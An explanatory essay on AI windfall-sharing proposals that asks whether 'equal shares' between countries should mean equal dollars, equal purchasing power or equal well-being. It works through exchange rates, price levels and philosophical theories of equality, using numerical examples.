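# What counts as an equal share when AI windfalls are distributed across countries

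## What AI windfall pledges promise and what they leave undefined

A windfall commitment is a promise, by contract, law or treaty, to share part of very large AI profits with people outside the firm that earns them and outside its home country. The idea is a response to a forecast, which may prove wrong, that AI will do much of the work people now do for wages and the income will go instead to the shareholders of a few companies. Since 2020, researchers, campaigners and some of the companies have proposed ways to spread that income more widely. They have focused mostly on how to raise the money and have given far less thought to how to divide it between countries. They usually describe the division as "equal" or "for all", which doesn't specify how much each country should get.

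If a fund promises every person on Earth the same share, its founders must still decide how much to pay a woman in Zurich and a woman in Lagos. They could send each the same number of US dollars, but the woman in Lagos could buy a good deal more with hers because rent, food and haircuts cost less there. They could instead adjust for local prices so that each woman can buy the same amount where she lives, but this would send more dollars to Zurich, the richer city. A third option is to aim for the same effect on each woman's life. All three could fairly be called "the same share", so the fund has to choose one before it can set the payments.

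### Global proposals

Much of the current discussion starts from *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. They proposed that AI firms sign a contract early, while enormous profits are still unlikely and signing therefore costs little. A firm would owe money only if its annual profits passed a set fraction of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. In their illustrative schedule, a firm pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on the slice between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the slice between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above. In their example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product might be $268 trillion in 2010 dollars. It would owe nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion,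 or about $488 billion. Divided among eight billion people, that is roughly $61 each for the year.

O'Keefe and colleagues are far less precise about how to distribute the money than about how to collect it. They ask whether all states should get equal shares, whether to allocate the money per capita, and whether poorer states should get "more or quicker aid", but they answer none of these questions. They call the goals "under-defined and open to debate".

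An appendix sketches three possible distributors, each of which implies a different division. Under the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, experts would make grants wherever a dollar does the most good. Because the best opportunities are mainly in the poorest countries, O'Keefe and colleagues expected residents of other countries to object, and suggested a set annual amount for projects in every country, possibly in proportion to population. The AI for Good Fund would finance teams that apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, and would make no payments to individuals. Only the Windfall Trust would treat all living people, "or perhaps all adults", as equal beneficiaries.

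Equal beneficiaries would ordinarily expect equal fractions of the pot, which suggests equal dollar amounts, but the sketch does not mention currencies or local prices. Its passing reference to adults also matters, because an adults-only rule moves money from countries with many children to countries with few.

Critics have mostly attacked other parts of the plan. In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, an essay for the research group Collective Intelligence Project, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object that the clause pays out only after wealth has become extremely concentrated, when the firm may be powerful enough to get around it. They mention only in passing that the 2020 proposal left the allocation open.

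An organisation called the Windfall Trust has since taken up the name. In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova, one of its founding researchers, argues for a global dividend of recurring payments to individuals, on the grounds that AI draws on public data and on knowledge that humanity built up together. Every person would hold a claim, but Yelizarova would begin with an income floor for the poorest communities and widen it over time, so a resident of Zurich would get nothing for years. Yelizarova does not settle whether the floor eventually becomes an equal payment to all.

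Her precedents do not show how to compare prices across countries either. Alaska pays each resident an oil dividend, typically between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, and the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members between $3,000 and $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Both show that a fund can pay individuals for decades, but they pay US dollars to people who mostly live in the United States, so their managers have never had to make that comparison.

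Other campaigners are even vaguer about how to divide the money. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* proposes a Global AI Commons Fund to pay for a universal basic income (UBI), a regular unconditional payment to everyone. It lists six ways to raise money, including a levy of 10–15% on AI companies' revenues above $1 billion and a tax on AI chips. It describes the division only as a payment to "every eligible citizen" at state, national or global level, without defining who is eligible or how much they would receive.

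More than 1,000 people, including the economist Vernon Smith and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, have signed The AI Pledge for Humanity. They promise to champion "permanent, regular, unconditional payments to all" but name no amount or currency. Their wording also leaves unclear whether everyone would receive the same sum. "Dividend" suggests they would, as with shares in a company, but the signers also want every person to have enough to live on, which costs more dollars in Zurich than in Lagos.

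In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) reviewed the wider field and found that distribution within recipient countries is also unresolved, including who should get the money and whether it should go directly to individuals or through governments. Paying individuals lets outsiders decide how to allocate resources within a country, while paying governments invites political interference.

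### National schemes

The proposals with the most political backing in 2026 are mostly national in scope. In April, OpenAI published a policy paper that proposes a Public Wealth Fund. The fund would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay its returns directly to citizens, according to the passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the paper deals mostly with the United States but states that the solutions "must ultimately be global". The accompanying web page, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

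Senator Bernie Sanders went further in June with a bill to put half of the largest American AI companies into public ownership. McNeal reported in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026) that the resulting fund would be worth around $7 trillion, and that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in the United States about $1,000. If the same dividend, some $350 billion, were shared across the whole world, each person would get about $44. The choice of recipients therefore changes the payment more than twentyfold. These figures don't adjust for price differences between countries.

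A national scheme largely avoids the problem of differing prices and currencies. Sanders's $1,000 would buy more in rural Mississippi than in Manhattan, but that gap is far smaller than the one between Lagos and Zurich, and all recipients would use the same currency.

Similar plans exist elsewhere. In August, the British MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026) on a South Korean proposal to pay citizens an "AI dividend" out of surplus tax revenue, and on Elon Musk's offer to give every American child one share in SpaceX. The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) that OpenAI was in early talks in July to give the US administration a 5% stake.

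In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. Anthropic might use the fund for large donations to nonprofits or for "direct distributions to specific populations", and it has not limited those populations to the United States. A week later, the fund's recipients and governance were still undecided, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

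None of these 2026 schemes, global or national, contains a rule for dividing money between countries. Anyone drafting one has to start from the economics of comparing prices between countries.

### Exchange rates, price levels and average incomes

A plain lunch that costs $10 in the United States can illustrate the four main measures. The example uses two imaginary countries, one expensive and one cheap, with invented figures.

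The market exchange rate is the rate at which one currency trades for another. In the expensive country, a dollar trades for one crown and lunch costs 12 crowns. In the cheap country, a dollar trades for 1,000 shillings and lunch costs 4,000 shillings. At market rates, an American visitor therefore pays $12 for lunch in the expensive country and $4 in the cheap one.

Purchasing power parity (PPP) is the number of units of local money that buys what one US dollar buys in the United States. If $10 and 4,000 shillings buy the same lunch, the PPP is 400 shillings to the dollar, well below the market exchange rate of 1,000. In the expensive country, it is 1.2 crowns to the dollar. Statisticians compare the prices of many goods and services to calculate PPP.

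A country's price level is its PPP divided by its market exchange rate. It is the cost, in market dollars, of what one dollar buys in the United States. In this example, it is 0.4 in the cheap country, where prices average 40% of those in the United States, and 1.2 in the expensive one.

Gross national income (GNI) per capita, the total income of a country's residents divided by their number, is the usual measure of how rich a country is on average. Suppose it is 72,000 crowns in the expensive country and 1.2 million shillings in the cheap one. At market exchange rates, these incomes are $72,000 and $1,200, a ratio of 60 to 1. At purchasing power parity (PPP), they are $60,000 and $3,000, a ratio of 20 to 1. Both ratios are correct, but the first compares what the incomes could buy on world markets and the second compares what they buy at home. The choice of rate also changes the profit threshold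 in the Windfall Clause, because the threshold depends on gross world product, which differs at the two rates.

Some things cost as much in a poor country as in a rich one. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a leading AI subscription, which cost $20 a month worldwide in January 2025. A year's subscription, at $240, is at least a fifth of average yearly income in low-income countries, where GNI per capita is $1,145 or less. A windfall payment may buy more food in a poor country than in a rich one, but it buys the same number of months of the subscription.

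### Three readings of "equal"

Now let a fund have $240 to divide between two people, one with the average income in each country.

| Reading of "equal" | Person in the dear country | Person in the cheap country |
|---|---|---|
| Same dollars | $120, or 10 lunches | $120, or 30 lunches |
| Same purchasing power | $180, or 15 lunches | $60, or 15 lunches |
| Same gain in well-being | $236, or about 20 lunches | $4, or about 1 lunch |

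The equal-dollar rule gives everyone the same sum at market exchange rates. It needs no price statistics, and anyone can check it. But the same sum buys more goods in countries with lower prices.

The equal-purchasing-power rule gives everyone a sum that buys the same amount where they live. The fund splits the money in proportion to the two price levels, 1.2 to 0.4, so the person in the more expensive country receives three times as many dollars. Countries with low prices are mostly poor, so this rule usually sends more money to rich countries than the equal-dollar rule does.

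The well-being line uses economists' common assumption that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they already have. A number called inequality aversion, written η (eta), measures how fast the dollar's value falls. At η = 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The person in the more expensive country can already buy 20 times as much as the person in the other country, so at η = 1 she needs 20 times the goods to feel the same gain, and nearly the whole fund goes to her.

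Few people who appeal to well-being want everyone to gain the same amount of it. O'Keefe and colleagues, for example, argue for moving money towards the poor because an extra dollar is worth less to people who have more. The argument works, but it aims at a larger total gain or a smaller final gap between people, and equal gains serve neither aim. It leads to a needs-weighted rule, under which people or countries with lower incomes get larger sums. A drafter who writes "equal benefit for all" but means "more for those who have less" has written nearly the opposite, because equal gains in well-being would require larger sums for the rich.

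### What a drafter has to decide

The decisions come in an order, because an early answer can remove a later question.

1. Who holds a claim? "All living people", "all adults" and "every eligible citizen" are different groups, and they give different totals for each country.
2. What should the payments make equal: dollars, goods or well-being?
3. If local prices matter, how will the fund compare them? The drafter has to choose whose shopping basket to price and which published PPPs to use, and allow for the error in them. An equal-dollar rule skips this step.
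4. Which exchange rate applies, on which date, and does the money arrive as dollars, as local currency or in some other form?
5. Do people with lower incomes get more, and if so, how steeply should payments fall as income rises?
6. How does all this read as a formula? The clause has to name the payees, whether persons or states, and its sources of data, so that two accountants working separately arrive at the same payment for Lagos.

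## Equal dollars versus equal purchasing power

If every person holds an equal claim, either of two formulas can turn that claim into payments. Let F be the fund in US dollars, nᵢ the population of country i, N the total population of all the countries, and pᵢ the price level of country i.

Under the equal-dollar rule, everyone receives:

F / N

Under the equal-purchasing-power rule, each resident of country i receives:

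pᵢ × F / Σ(nⱼ pⱼ)

The Σ is an instruction to multiply each country's population by its price level and add up the results.

The second formula comes from working out how large a basket of goods the fund can buy for everyone. A basket worth g dollars at American prices costs g × pᵢ dollars in country i, so one basket for every person costs g × Σ(nⱼ pⱼ). Setting this equal to the fund, F, gives g = F / Σ(nⱼ pⱼ). A resident of country i then needs g × pᵢ dollars to buy the basket at home.

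The same payment equals (F / N) × (pᵢ / p̄), where p̄ is the population-weighted average price level. The price adjustment therefore gives a country more than equal dollars would if its prices are above p̄, and less if they are below it.

### A fund for two people

If a $200 fund is split between one person in a country with a price level of 1 and another in a country with a price level of 0.25, the equal-dollar rule pays each of them $100. The equal-purchasing-power rule divides the $200 by the sum of the price levels, 1.25, to get $160, then multiplies that by each person's price level, so the first person receives $160 and the second $40.

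| | Price level | Equal dollars: payment | What it buys | Equal purchasing power: payment | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dear country | 1 | $100 | 100 | $160 | 160 |
| Cheap country | 0.25 | $100 | 400 | $40 | 160 |
| Both | | $200 | 500 | $200 | 320 |

One unit of goods here is whatever a dollar buys in the United States.

The price adjustment moves $60 from the cheap country to the expensive one and reduces the total goods the money buys from 500 units to 320. Each dollar moved would have bought four units in the cheap country but buys only one in the expensive country, so the person in the expensive country gains 60 units and the person in the cheap country loses 240.

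If a fund of size F is split among countries with price levels p, equal dollars buy F times the average of 1/p in total, while equal purchasing power buys F divided by the average of p. The first total is larger whenever price levels differ. In the toy case, the average of 1/p is 2.5 and the average of p is 0.625, so the totals are 200 × 2.5 = 500 and 200 / 0.625 = 320.

However, the quantity of goods is a poor argument for equal dollars on its own, because a fund that aimed only to maximize quantity would send all $200 to the cheap country and buy 800 units. Whether equal dollars or equal goods is the fairer reading of "equal" is an ethical question that arithmetic can't settle.

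The equal-purchasing-power rule lets everyone buy the same average basket of goods, but it leaves large gaps in what people can import. If an AI subscription costs $20 a month everywhere, the $40 paid to a person in the cheap country buys two months, while the $160 paid to a person in the expensive country buys eight.

### Why poor countries are cheaper

In the toy case, the cheaper country is also the poorer one, and this is mostly true of real countries too. The World Bank (2024) notes that prices generally rise with a country's income. Economists call this the Penn effect, after the University of Pennsylvania, where researchers built the first large sets of international price comparisons.

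National output figures show how much prices differ between countries. A country's price level is its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything produced there in a year, at the market exchange rate divided by its GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP). Our World in Data, following the World Bank's method, explains that GDP at market rates reflects both prices and volumes, while GDP at PPP reflects only volumes. In the October 2026 forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the advanced economies together produce $74.2 trillion at market rates and $87.7 trillion at PPP, an average price level of 0.85. For sub-Saharan Africa the figures are $2.5 trillion and $8.1 trillion, or 0.31.

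The standard explanation for lower prices in poor countries dates from 1964, when Béla Balassa and Paul Samuelson each published a version of it. It relies on the difference between goods that cross borders and services that don't. Suppose shirts sell for $5 everywhere because traders ship them to wherever the price is higher. A worker makes 40 shirts a day in a rich country and 8 in a poor one, so employers can pay $200 a day in the first and $40 in the second. Barbers could leave for the shirt factory, so they have to earn about the same as shirt workers. A barber gives ten haircuts a day in either country, so a haircut costs about $20 in the rich country and $4 in the poor one.

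A basket of four shirts and one haircut costs $40 in the rich country and $24 in the poor one, so the poor country's price level is 0.6 times the rich country's. Barbers are equally good in both countries, but haircuts cost less in the poor one because its factories are less productive, which keeps wages low.

Jagdish Bhagwati explained the same result differently in 1984, without assuming a gap in technology. Poor countries have many workers and little machinery, so labour is cheap, and services use a lot of labour. In both accounts, low wages make local services cheap.

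Prices are higher in richer countries only on average, so adjusting for them does not always favour rich countries. On the IMF's 2026 figures, Haiti has a price level of about 1.03, slightly above that of the United States, while Taiwan, which is more than ten times richer per person, has one of 0.42. The equal-purchasing-power rule would therefore pay a Haitian nearly two and a half times as much as a Taiwanese person. A very poor country can become expensive in dollars when its exchange rate barely moves while domestic prices rise sharply.

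### What AI could do to the price gaps

A windfall commitment might not pay out for decades, and by then AI may have changed the price levels in the formula. The shirt example can show the direction of that change. In each row of the table, output per worker doubles in one place and everything else stays the same.

| Where output per worker doubles | Basket in the rich country | Basket in the poor country | Price level of the poor country |
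|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $40 | $24 | 0.60 |
| Rich country's shirt factories | $60 | $24 | 0.40 |
| Poor country's shirt factories | $40 | $28 | 0.70 |
| Rich country's barbers | $30 | $24 | 0.80 |

The gap in price levels between rich and poor countries therefore widens if AI mainly helps rich countries make things they sell abroad, such as software. It narrows if poor countries adopt AI in their own export industries, or if AI makes local services in rich countries cheaper. AI could also turn some local services into traded ones. A tutoring or medical service sold over the internet at one worldwide price costs the same in Lagos and Zurich, so the larger the share of household spending that goes to such services, the closer relative price levels come to 1.

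Current evidence on growth points towards the first of these. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) found that AI-driven demand was boosting countries in the global technology supply chain, while growth elsewhere was uneven. By October, the IMF was warning that the AI boom and soaring energy costs were widening economic divides, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). If wages follow output, services in the faster-growing countries should become more expensive relative to services elsewhere.

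A booming export industry doesn't automatically raise the price of local services such as haircuts. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) estimates that the economy of Taiwan, which makes many of the world's AI chips, grew by 8.7% in 2025, yet prices there are still well under half the American level. The link between exports and local prices would be weaker still under the forecast behind windfall commitments. If machines make the shirts and their owners keep the income, factory wages need not rise, and barbers' wages need not rise either.

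The past decade should also make a drafter cautious about expecting price gaps between countries to close by themselves. Emerging and developing economies grew faster than advanced ones in every year from 2018 to 2025. Yet on the same IMF figures, world output at market rates fell from 66% of its PPP value in 2018 to a forecast 57% in 2026, so average world prices moved further below American ones. A stronger dollar and a growing share of output from cheaper countries can each cause such a fall, and neither depends on the productivity of service workers such as barbers.

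### Four countries

The United States, Switzerland, India and Nigeria cover most of the range of prices and incomes. The table uses rounded 2026 populations and the IMF's October 2026 GDP forecasts.

| | Population (millions) | GDP per person, market rates | GDP per person, PPP | Price level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 350 | $93,000 | $93,000 | 1.00 |
| Switzerland | 9 | $126,000 | $108,000 | 1.16 |
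| India | 1,480 | $2,700 | $13,000 | 0.21 |
| Nigeria | 240 | $1,600 | $10,000 | 0.16 |

The average Swiss resident produces nearly 80 times as much as the average Nigerian at market exchange rates and about 11 times as much at purchasing power parity.

The table uses GDP per person in place of GNI per capita, which adds income that residents earn abroad and subtracts what foreigners earn in the country. The choice of year and exchange rate can matter more than that difference. Financial Nigeria's *Nigeria retains lower-middle income status in World Bank global income update* puts Nigeria's 2025 GNI per capita at about $1,250, over a fifth below the table's figure, and the World Bank's estimate of Nigeria's 2025 GDP is also far below the IMF's forecast for 2026.

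The price levels cover all of GDP, including machinery, buildings and government services. People will spend their payments on food, rent and clothes, so a real fund would do better to use the World Bank's separate series for household spending, *Price level index (Households and NPISHs Final consumption expenditure)*. (NPISHs are non-profit institutions that serve households, such as charities.) Multiplying the price level by the market exchange rate gives the PPP itself, in rupees or naira per dollar.

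If the fund holds $100 for each of the 2,079 million people in the four countries, it totals $207.9 billion. Multiplying each country's population by its price level and adding the results gives 350 + 10.4 + 310.8 + 38.4, or about 710 million. Dividing the fund by that sum gives each person a basket worth $293 at American prices.

| | Equal dollars: each person | What it buys at US prices | Country total | Equal purchasing power: each person | What it buys at US prices | Country total |
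|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $100 | $100 | $35.0 billion | $293 | $293 | $102.5 billion |
| Switzerland | $100 | $86 | $0.9 billion | $340 | $293 | $3.1 billion |
| India | $100 | $476 | $148.0 billion | $62 | $293 | $91.1 billion |
| Nigeria | $100 | $625 | $24.0 billion | $47 | $293 | $11.2 billion |

Adjusting for prices moves about $70 billion from India and Nigeria to the United States and Switzerland, which is 40% of what the two poorer countries would get under equal dollars. The United States has 17% of the four countries' population but gets 49% of the money. A Nigerian receives less than a sixth of what an American receives, though supporters could truthfully call the shares equal because they have the same purchasing power.

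Equal purchasing power also reduces what the fund can buy in total. The four populations can together buy goods worth about $891 billion at American prices under equal dollars, but $609 billion under equal purchasing power, almost a third less. Both totals assume that the payments don't raise local prices. That is a bigger assumption in Nigeria than in Switzerland, because $100 is about 6% of Nigeria's annual output per person.

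These results are sensitive to price levels. If AI widened the gaps so far that India's and Nigeria's price levels halved, the equal-purchasing-power rule would pay an American $389, an Indian $41 and a Nigerian $31. If the two countries' price levels instead rose to the American level, everyone outside Switzerland would get almost exactly $100 and the choice between the rules would hardly matter. The World Bank's GDP figures for 2025 imply a Nigerian price level of 0.13 instead of 0.16, and that change alone cuts a Nigerian's payment from $47 to $38.

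According to World Bank guidance reproduced by Our World in Data, price levels are suitable for comparing prices between countries but have limitations for comparing the cost of living. The guidance also advises against using them as a precise measure for strict rankings. The equal-purchasing-power rule needs more accurate price levels than a ranking does, because it multiplies each person's payment by them.

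### A threshold of 1% of gross world product

Price levels also affect a windfall commitment if it sets its profit threshold as a share of gross world product. In the schedule that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched in 2020, the rate on further profits jumps from 1% to 20% once profits reach 1% of gross world product. A clause that mentions only "gross world product" doesn't specify whether to measure it at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which give very different totals.

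The IMF's October forecasts put world output in 2026 at about $128 trillion at market exchange rates, the figure in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). At purchasing power parity (PPP), the forecast is about $224 trillion, because output in countries with lower prices counts for more. The 1% threshold is therefore about $1.28 trillion at market exchange rates and $2.24 trillion at PPP.

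At market rates, a firm with a profit of $2 trillion in 2026 owes 1% of its profit between $128 billion and $1.28 trillion, which is $11.5 billion, and 20% of the remaining $720 billion, which is $144 billion, for a total of about $155.5 billion. At PPP, the firm never reaches the 20% rate and owes 1% of everything above $224 billion, or $17.8 billion. Split equally among eight billion people, the total is about $19 each at market rates and about $2 each at PPP. The choice of measure therefore changes how much money there is to share, however it is divided.

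The gap between the two thresholds has also been growing. On the April figures in the IMF's appendix, the PPP threshold was 52% higher than the market-rate one in 2018 and is 76% higher in 2026. The forecast for 2031 is $2.85 trillion at PPP and $1.58 trillion at market rates, a gap of 80%. If a clause doesn't make clear which measure applies, the firm that signed it would have a growing reason to argue for PPP.

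Market rates fit this purpose better because the firm converts its profit into dollars at market rates, and the comparison with world output should use the same rates. The advantage of PPP, as the World Bank points out, is that it avoids the ups and downs of exchange rates. At market rates, a sharp rise in the dollar shrinks measured world output and lowers the threshold, even if no country produces less. Averaging world output at market rates over several years would remove much of that movement without mixing market-rate and PPP dollars.

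A drafter can therefore reasonably use market rates for the threshold, which compares two sums of money, and PPPs for the payments, which matter for what people can buy with them.

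## What should be made equal: money, goods or well-being

A fund that uses PPPs to set its payments treats a share as a quantity of goods, while a fund that pays everyone the same number of dollars treats it as a sum of money. The two formulas reflect a disagreement about equality that is usually called "equality of what?", after the economist Amartya Sen's *Equality of What?* (1979). People who favour equality still have to decide what to equalise, because two people with the same income can lead very different lives if one of them is ill, lives somewhere cold or pays twice the rent.

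### Equal resources and the envy test

The best philosophical case for equal dollars comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In the second part of his essay *What Is Equality?* (1981), he argued that treating people as equals means devoting an equal share of resources to each person's life. He imagined shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island where nobody has a prior claim to anything. Each survivor gets the same number of clamshells to use as money, and an auctioneer sells everything on the island, adjusting prices until every item has a buyer.

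The survivors end up with different bundles, since one wants land for vegetables and another wants the beach. Dworkin still counted their shares as equal because nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own, a condition he called the envy test. Anyone who preferred another bundle could have bought it with the same number of clamshells.

The test depends on the prices. If many people want the beach, its buyer has to give up a lot of other things. According to Pomona College's teaching notes, *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, the value of a share should reflect its opportunity cost, meaning what other people lose by going without it.

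For goods that cross borders, this favours equal dollar payments. A barrel of oil or a month's AI subscription costs about the same everywhere, so a person who buys one reduces what is left for others by about the same amount wherever she lives. Under the equal-purchasing-power rule in the four-country example, the American receives $293 and the Nigerian $47, so the Nigerian can buy far less of these goods. She would rather have the American's payment, which in Nigeria would buy goods worth about $1,830 at American prices. If everyone receives the same number of dollars, nobody can prefer someone else's payment.

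The argument is weaker for rent, haircuts and other things that people have to buy where they live. A woman in Zurich could take her $100 to Lagos, but her job, family and language are in Switzerland. If local prices count as part of each person's bundle, her $100 buys $86 worth of goods at American prices, while the same $100 buys a woman in Lagos $625 worth. The woman in Zurich might well prefer the Lagos bundle. On this reading, equal dollars fail the envy test that equal purchasing power passes.

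Dworkin's survivors don't face this problem because they all bid in one auction. Borders divide the real bidders, which affects both women. Borders make it hard for the woman in Zurich to spend her money in Lagos, and they also make it hard for a barber in Lagos to sell his haircuts in Zurich, where he would earn many times as much. Immigration rules are part of the reason his work is cheap. Open borders would produce different prices from today's, and markets could clear at either set. According to Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), also a set of teaching notes, this is a general gap in Dworkin's theory, because more than one set of prices can pass the envy test and the test can't determine which set defines an equal share.

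The result also depends on how much the bundle includes. Dworkin meant the test to cover all of a person's resources, not one payment. Few people in Zurich would trade everything they have for the position of an average person in Lagos, since Switzerland is far richer than Nigeria even after adjusting for prices. A Swiss recipient who complains about local prices is comparing only the payment, the one item on which she does worse.

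Dworkin also counted people's physical and mental abilities as resources. To decide how much to compensate people for disabilities, he asked what insurance they would buy if they all faced the same risk of having one. If people could insure in the same way against disadvantages of their country of birth, they would presumably insure against a low real income, but would have little reason to insure against high prices that came with high wages. Extending his scheme to countries would therefore favour larger payments to the poor rather than a supplement for Zurich's high prices.

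### What people can do with the money

In his lecture, two years before Dworkin's essay, Sen raised an objection that applies to any view that measures equality in money or goods. He was arguing partly against the philosopher John Rawls, who compared people's positions by their "primary goods", things any rational person would want, such as income, rights and opportunities.

Sen's main example is a disabled man. If he gets less satisfaction than others from each extra dollar, a government that maximises total satisfaction will give him less money than everyone else. Under Rawls's principles, his disability makes no difference to his share. A government that equalises total satisfaction will help him if he is miserable, but not if he has a cheerful temperament. Sen thought the man had a claim to help in all these cases, based on what he is able to do, including moving about, eating properly,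 having clothes and shelter, and taking part in community life. Sen called these abilities basic capabilities, and accused Rawls of "fetishism" for valuing goods apart from what they do for people.

Local prices matter on this view because money is useful only for what people can do with it. Sen named location and climate among the reasons people's needs differ. If $100 buys a week's food in one place and a month's in another, a fund meant to improve nutrition can't treat the two payments as equal.

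But the equal-purchasing-power rule equalises baskets of goods, so Sen's charge of fetishism applies to it as well. The same basket does less for someone who has to heat a home through a Swiss winter. Sen also argued in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983) that people in different societies need different goods to achieve the same capability. Someone in a rich country may need a phone and an internet connection to take part in ordinary social life, while someone elsewhere can manage without them. Equalising capabilities could therefore require giving people in Zurich more goods, on top of the adjustment for prices.

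But Sen's view doesn't support paying a Swiss resident $340 and a Nigerian $47. He wanted people to have equal basic capabilities overall, and most people in Zurich can already eat, travel and find shelter. He also allowed for another use of the idea, in which a claim is stronger the more an extra dollar adds to someone's capabilities. That would favour Lagos too, since a dollar buys about seven times as much there as in Zurich and more people lack the basics. In both cases, local prices help to show who is worse off and how far money will go.

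The equal-purchasing-power rule makes more sense if the fund's founders want to give everyone the same gain, regardless of where people start. That aim is coherent, but they can't use Sen's argument to support it.

### Whether people choose to live somewhere expensive

Another defence of a larger payment for Zurich is that its residents can't help facing high prices. This takes up a debate that began with expensive tastes. Dworkin described a man called Louis who needs vintage claret and plovers' eggs to be as satisfied as other people are with ordinary food. Equalising satisfaction would mean giving Louis more money, which Dworkin thought was plainly unfair, so he argued for equal resources instead.

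Two critics, the philosophers Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen, agreed that Louis should get nothing extra, but for a different reason. Arneson's *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989) argued that people should have equal chances of satisfying their preferences, and should then bear the results of their choices. If two people start out equal and one loses everything in a bet with the other, the loser has no claim to be made equal again. Cohen's *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989) also distinguished between disadvantages that come from a person's choices and those that come from bad luck. On both views, Louis has no claim because he deliberately trained himself to like expensive food.

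Cohen's contrasting case is about prices. Paul loves photography, which he can't afford, and Fred loves fishing, which he can easily afford. Paul hates fishing and could not have helped hating it. His situation passes Dworkin's envy test, since he could buy Fred's fishing gear if he wanted it, but Cohen thought that an egalitarian should subsidise the photography. A person with such a taste may be quite happy to have it, but is unlucky that it "happens to be expensive".

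Arneson gives an example that is even closer to a windfall fund. A government subsidises two poor tribes that are identical except that one uses a drug made from peyote in its religious ceremonies and the other uses an alcoholic drink made from a different cactus. If the price of the peyote drug suddenly soars, the first tribe can fairly ask for a larger subsidy, even though its members would never want to give up their religion. The example supports adjusting payments for prices when people are otherwise in the same position.

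Whether Zurich is more like Louis's claret or Paul's camera depends partly on whether its residents could leave. Nobody chooses their country of birth, but people can move later, and a Swiss citizen can settle in Portugal far more easily than a Nigerian can settle in Switzerland. In *Basic Income, Globalization and Migration* (2010), the political philosophers Philippe Van Parijs and Yannick Vanderborght considered the same question for people in cold countries, who would pay more under an energy tax. One could say that these people should pay for choosing to stay where living costs more, but they may reasonably resent paying heavily "for wanting to live where their ancestors did". Van Parijs and Vanderborght did not say which view was right, but they expected the second to provoke strong political resistance to such a tax.

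Cohen offers a way to handle such mixed cases. Someone who could now overcome a disadvantage can ask for help to overcome it, but can't normally insist on compensation for keeping it unless overcoming it would involve a greater loss than compensating for it. This exception probably covers most people in expensive countries, because leaving home means losing relatives, work and a familiar language. If so, living in Zurich is mainly a circumstance, as the defender of larger payments claims.

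Facing high prices through no choice of one's own does not by itself justify a larger share, however. Cohen asks whether people have equal access to advantage overall, and he counts both resources and well-being as advantages. High prices in Zurich come with wages that more than offset them, so the average resident is not at a disadvantage. Arneson's tribes differ only in the price of one drug, whereas Zurich and Lagos differ in much more than prices. The argument for compensating people for high prices fits a poor person in an expensive country much better than it fits the average person in a rich one.

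### Low prices and low wages

Under the equal-purchasing-power rule, Nigerians receive less money because prices in Nigeria are low. The standard explanation is that local services are cheap there mainly because wages are low. Many recipients earn those wages, so a Nigerian barber's payment is smaller partly because his own work is poorly paid.

In the earlier example, a basket of four shirts and one haircut costs $40 in the rich country and $24 in the poor one, and a fund has $64 to divide between one person in each country. Suppose workers in the poor country's factories now produce half as many shirts, and wages there halve for everyone.

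| | Before | After wages halve in the poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Poor country: a day's wage | $40 | $20 |
| Poor country: price of the basket | $24 | $22 |
| Poor country: baskets a day's wage buys | 1.67 | 0.91 |
| Equal purchasing power: payment in the poor country | $24.00 | $22.71 |
| Equal purchasing power: payment in the rich country | $40.00 | $41.29 |
| Baskets each payment buys | 1.00 | 1.03 |

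The person in the poor country can now buy 45% less with her wage, and as a result the fund moves $1.29 from her to the person in the rich country. With equal dollar payments, she would have kept her $32.

A defender of the rule can point to the last row of the table, where the $22.71 buys slightly more than the $24 did because the haircut now costs $2 instead of $4. Low prices benefit anyone who spends money, whatever caused them. If each person received $32, the person in the poor country could buy 1.45 baskets and the person in the rich country only 0.8. It would be odd to promise equal shares but ignore that difference because of what caused the low prices.

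Each side is right about part of her situation. She loses from low wages and gains from low prices, and her real income, which reflects both, has fallen. The equal-purchasing-power rule adjusts only for prices, so it reduces her share because of the gain without compensating her for the loss.

Cohen discusses a case in which such a deduction would be fair. Jude needs less money than other people to be equally satisfied, even after he reads Hemingway and develops a taste for watching bullfights in Spain. Cohen would give him the fare to Spain, but thinks it not unreasonable for him to accept a somewhat lower income than others, because he gets so much out of his money. That reasoning depends on Jude being as well off as everyone else on less money, so it doesn't apply to a Nigerian on the average income, who can buy a great deal with a dollar but is still far worse off than an American.

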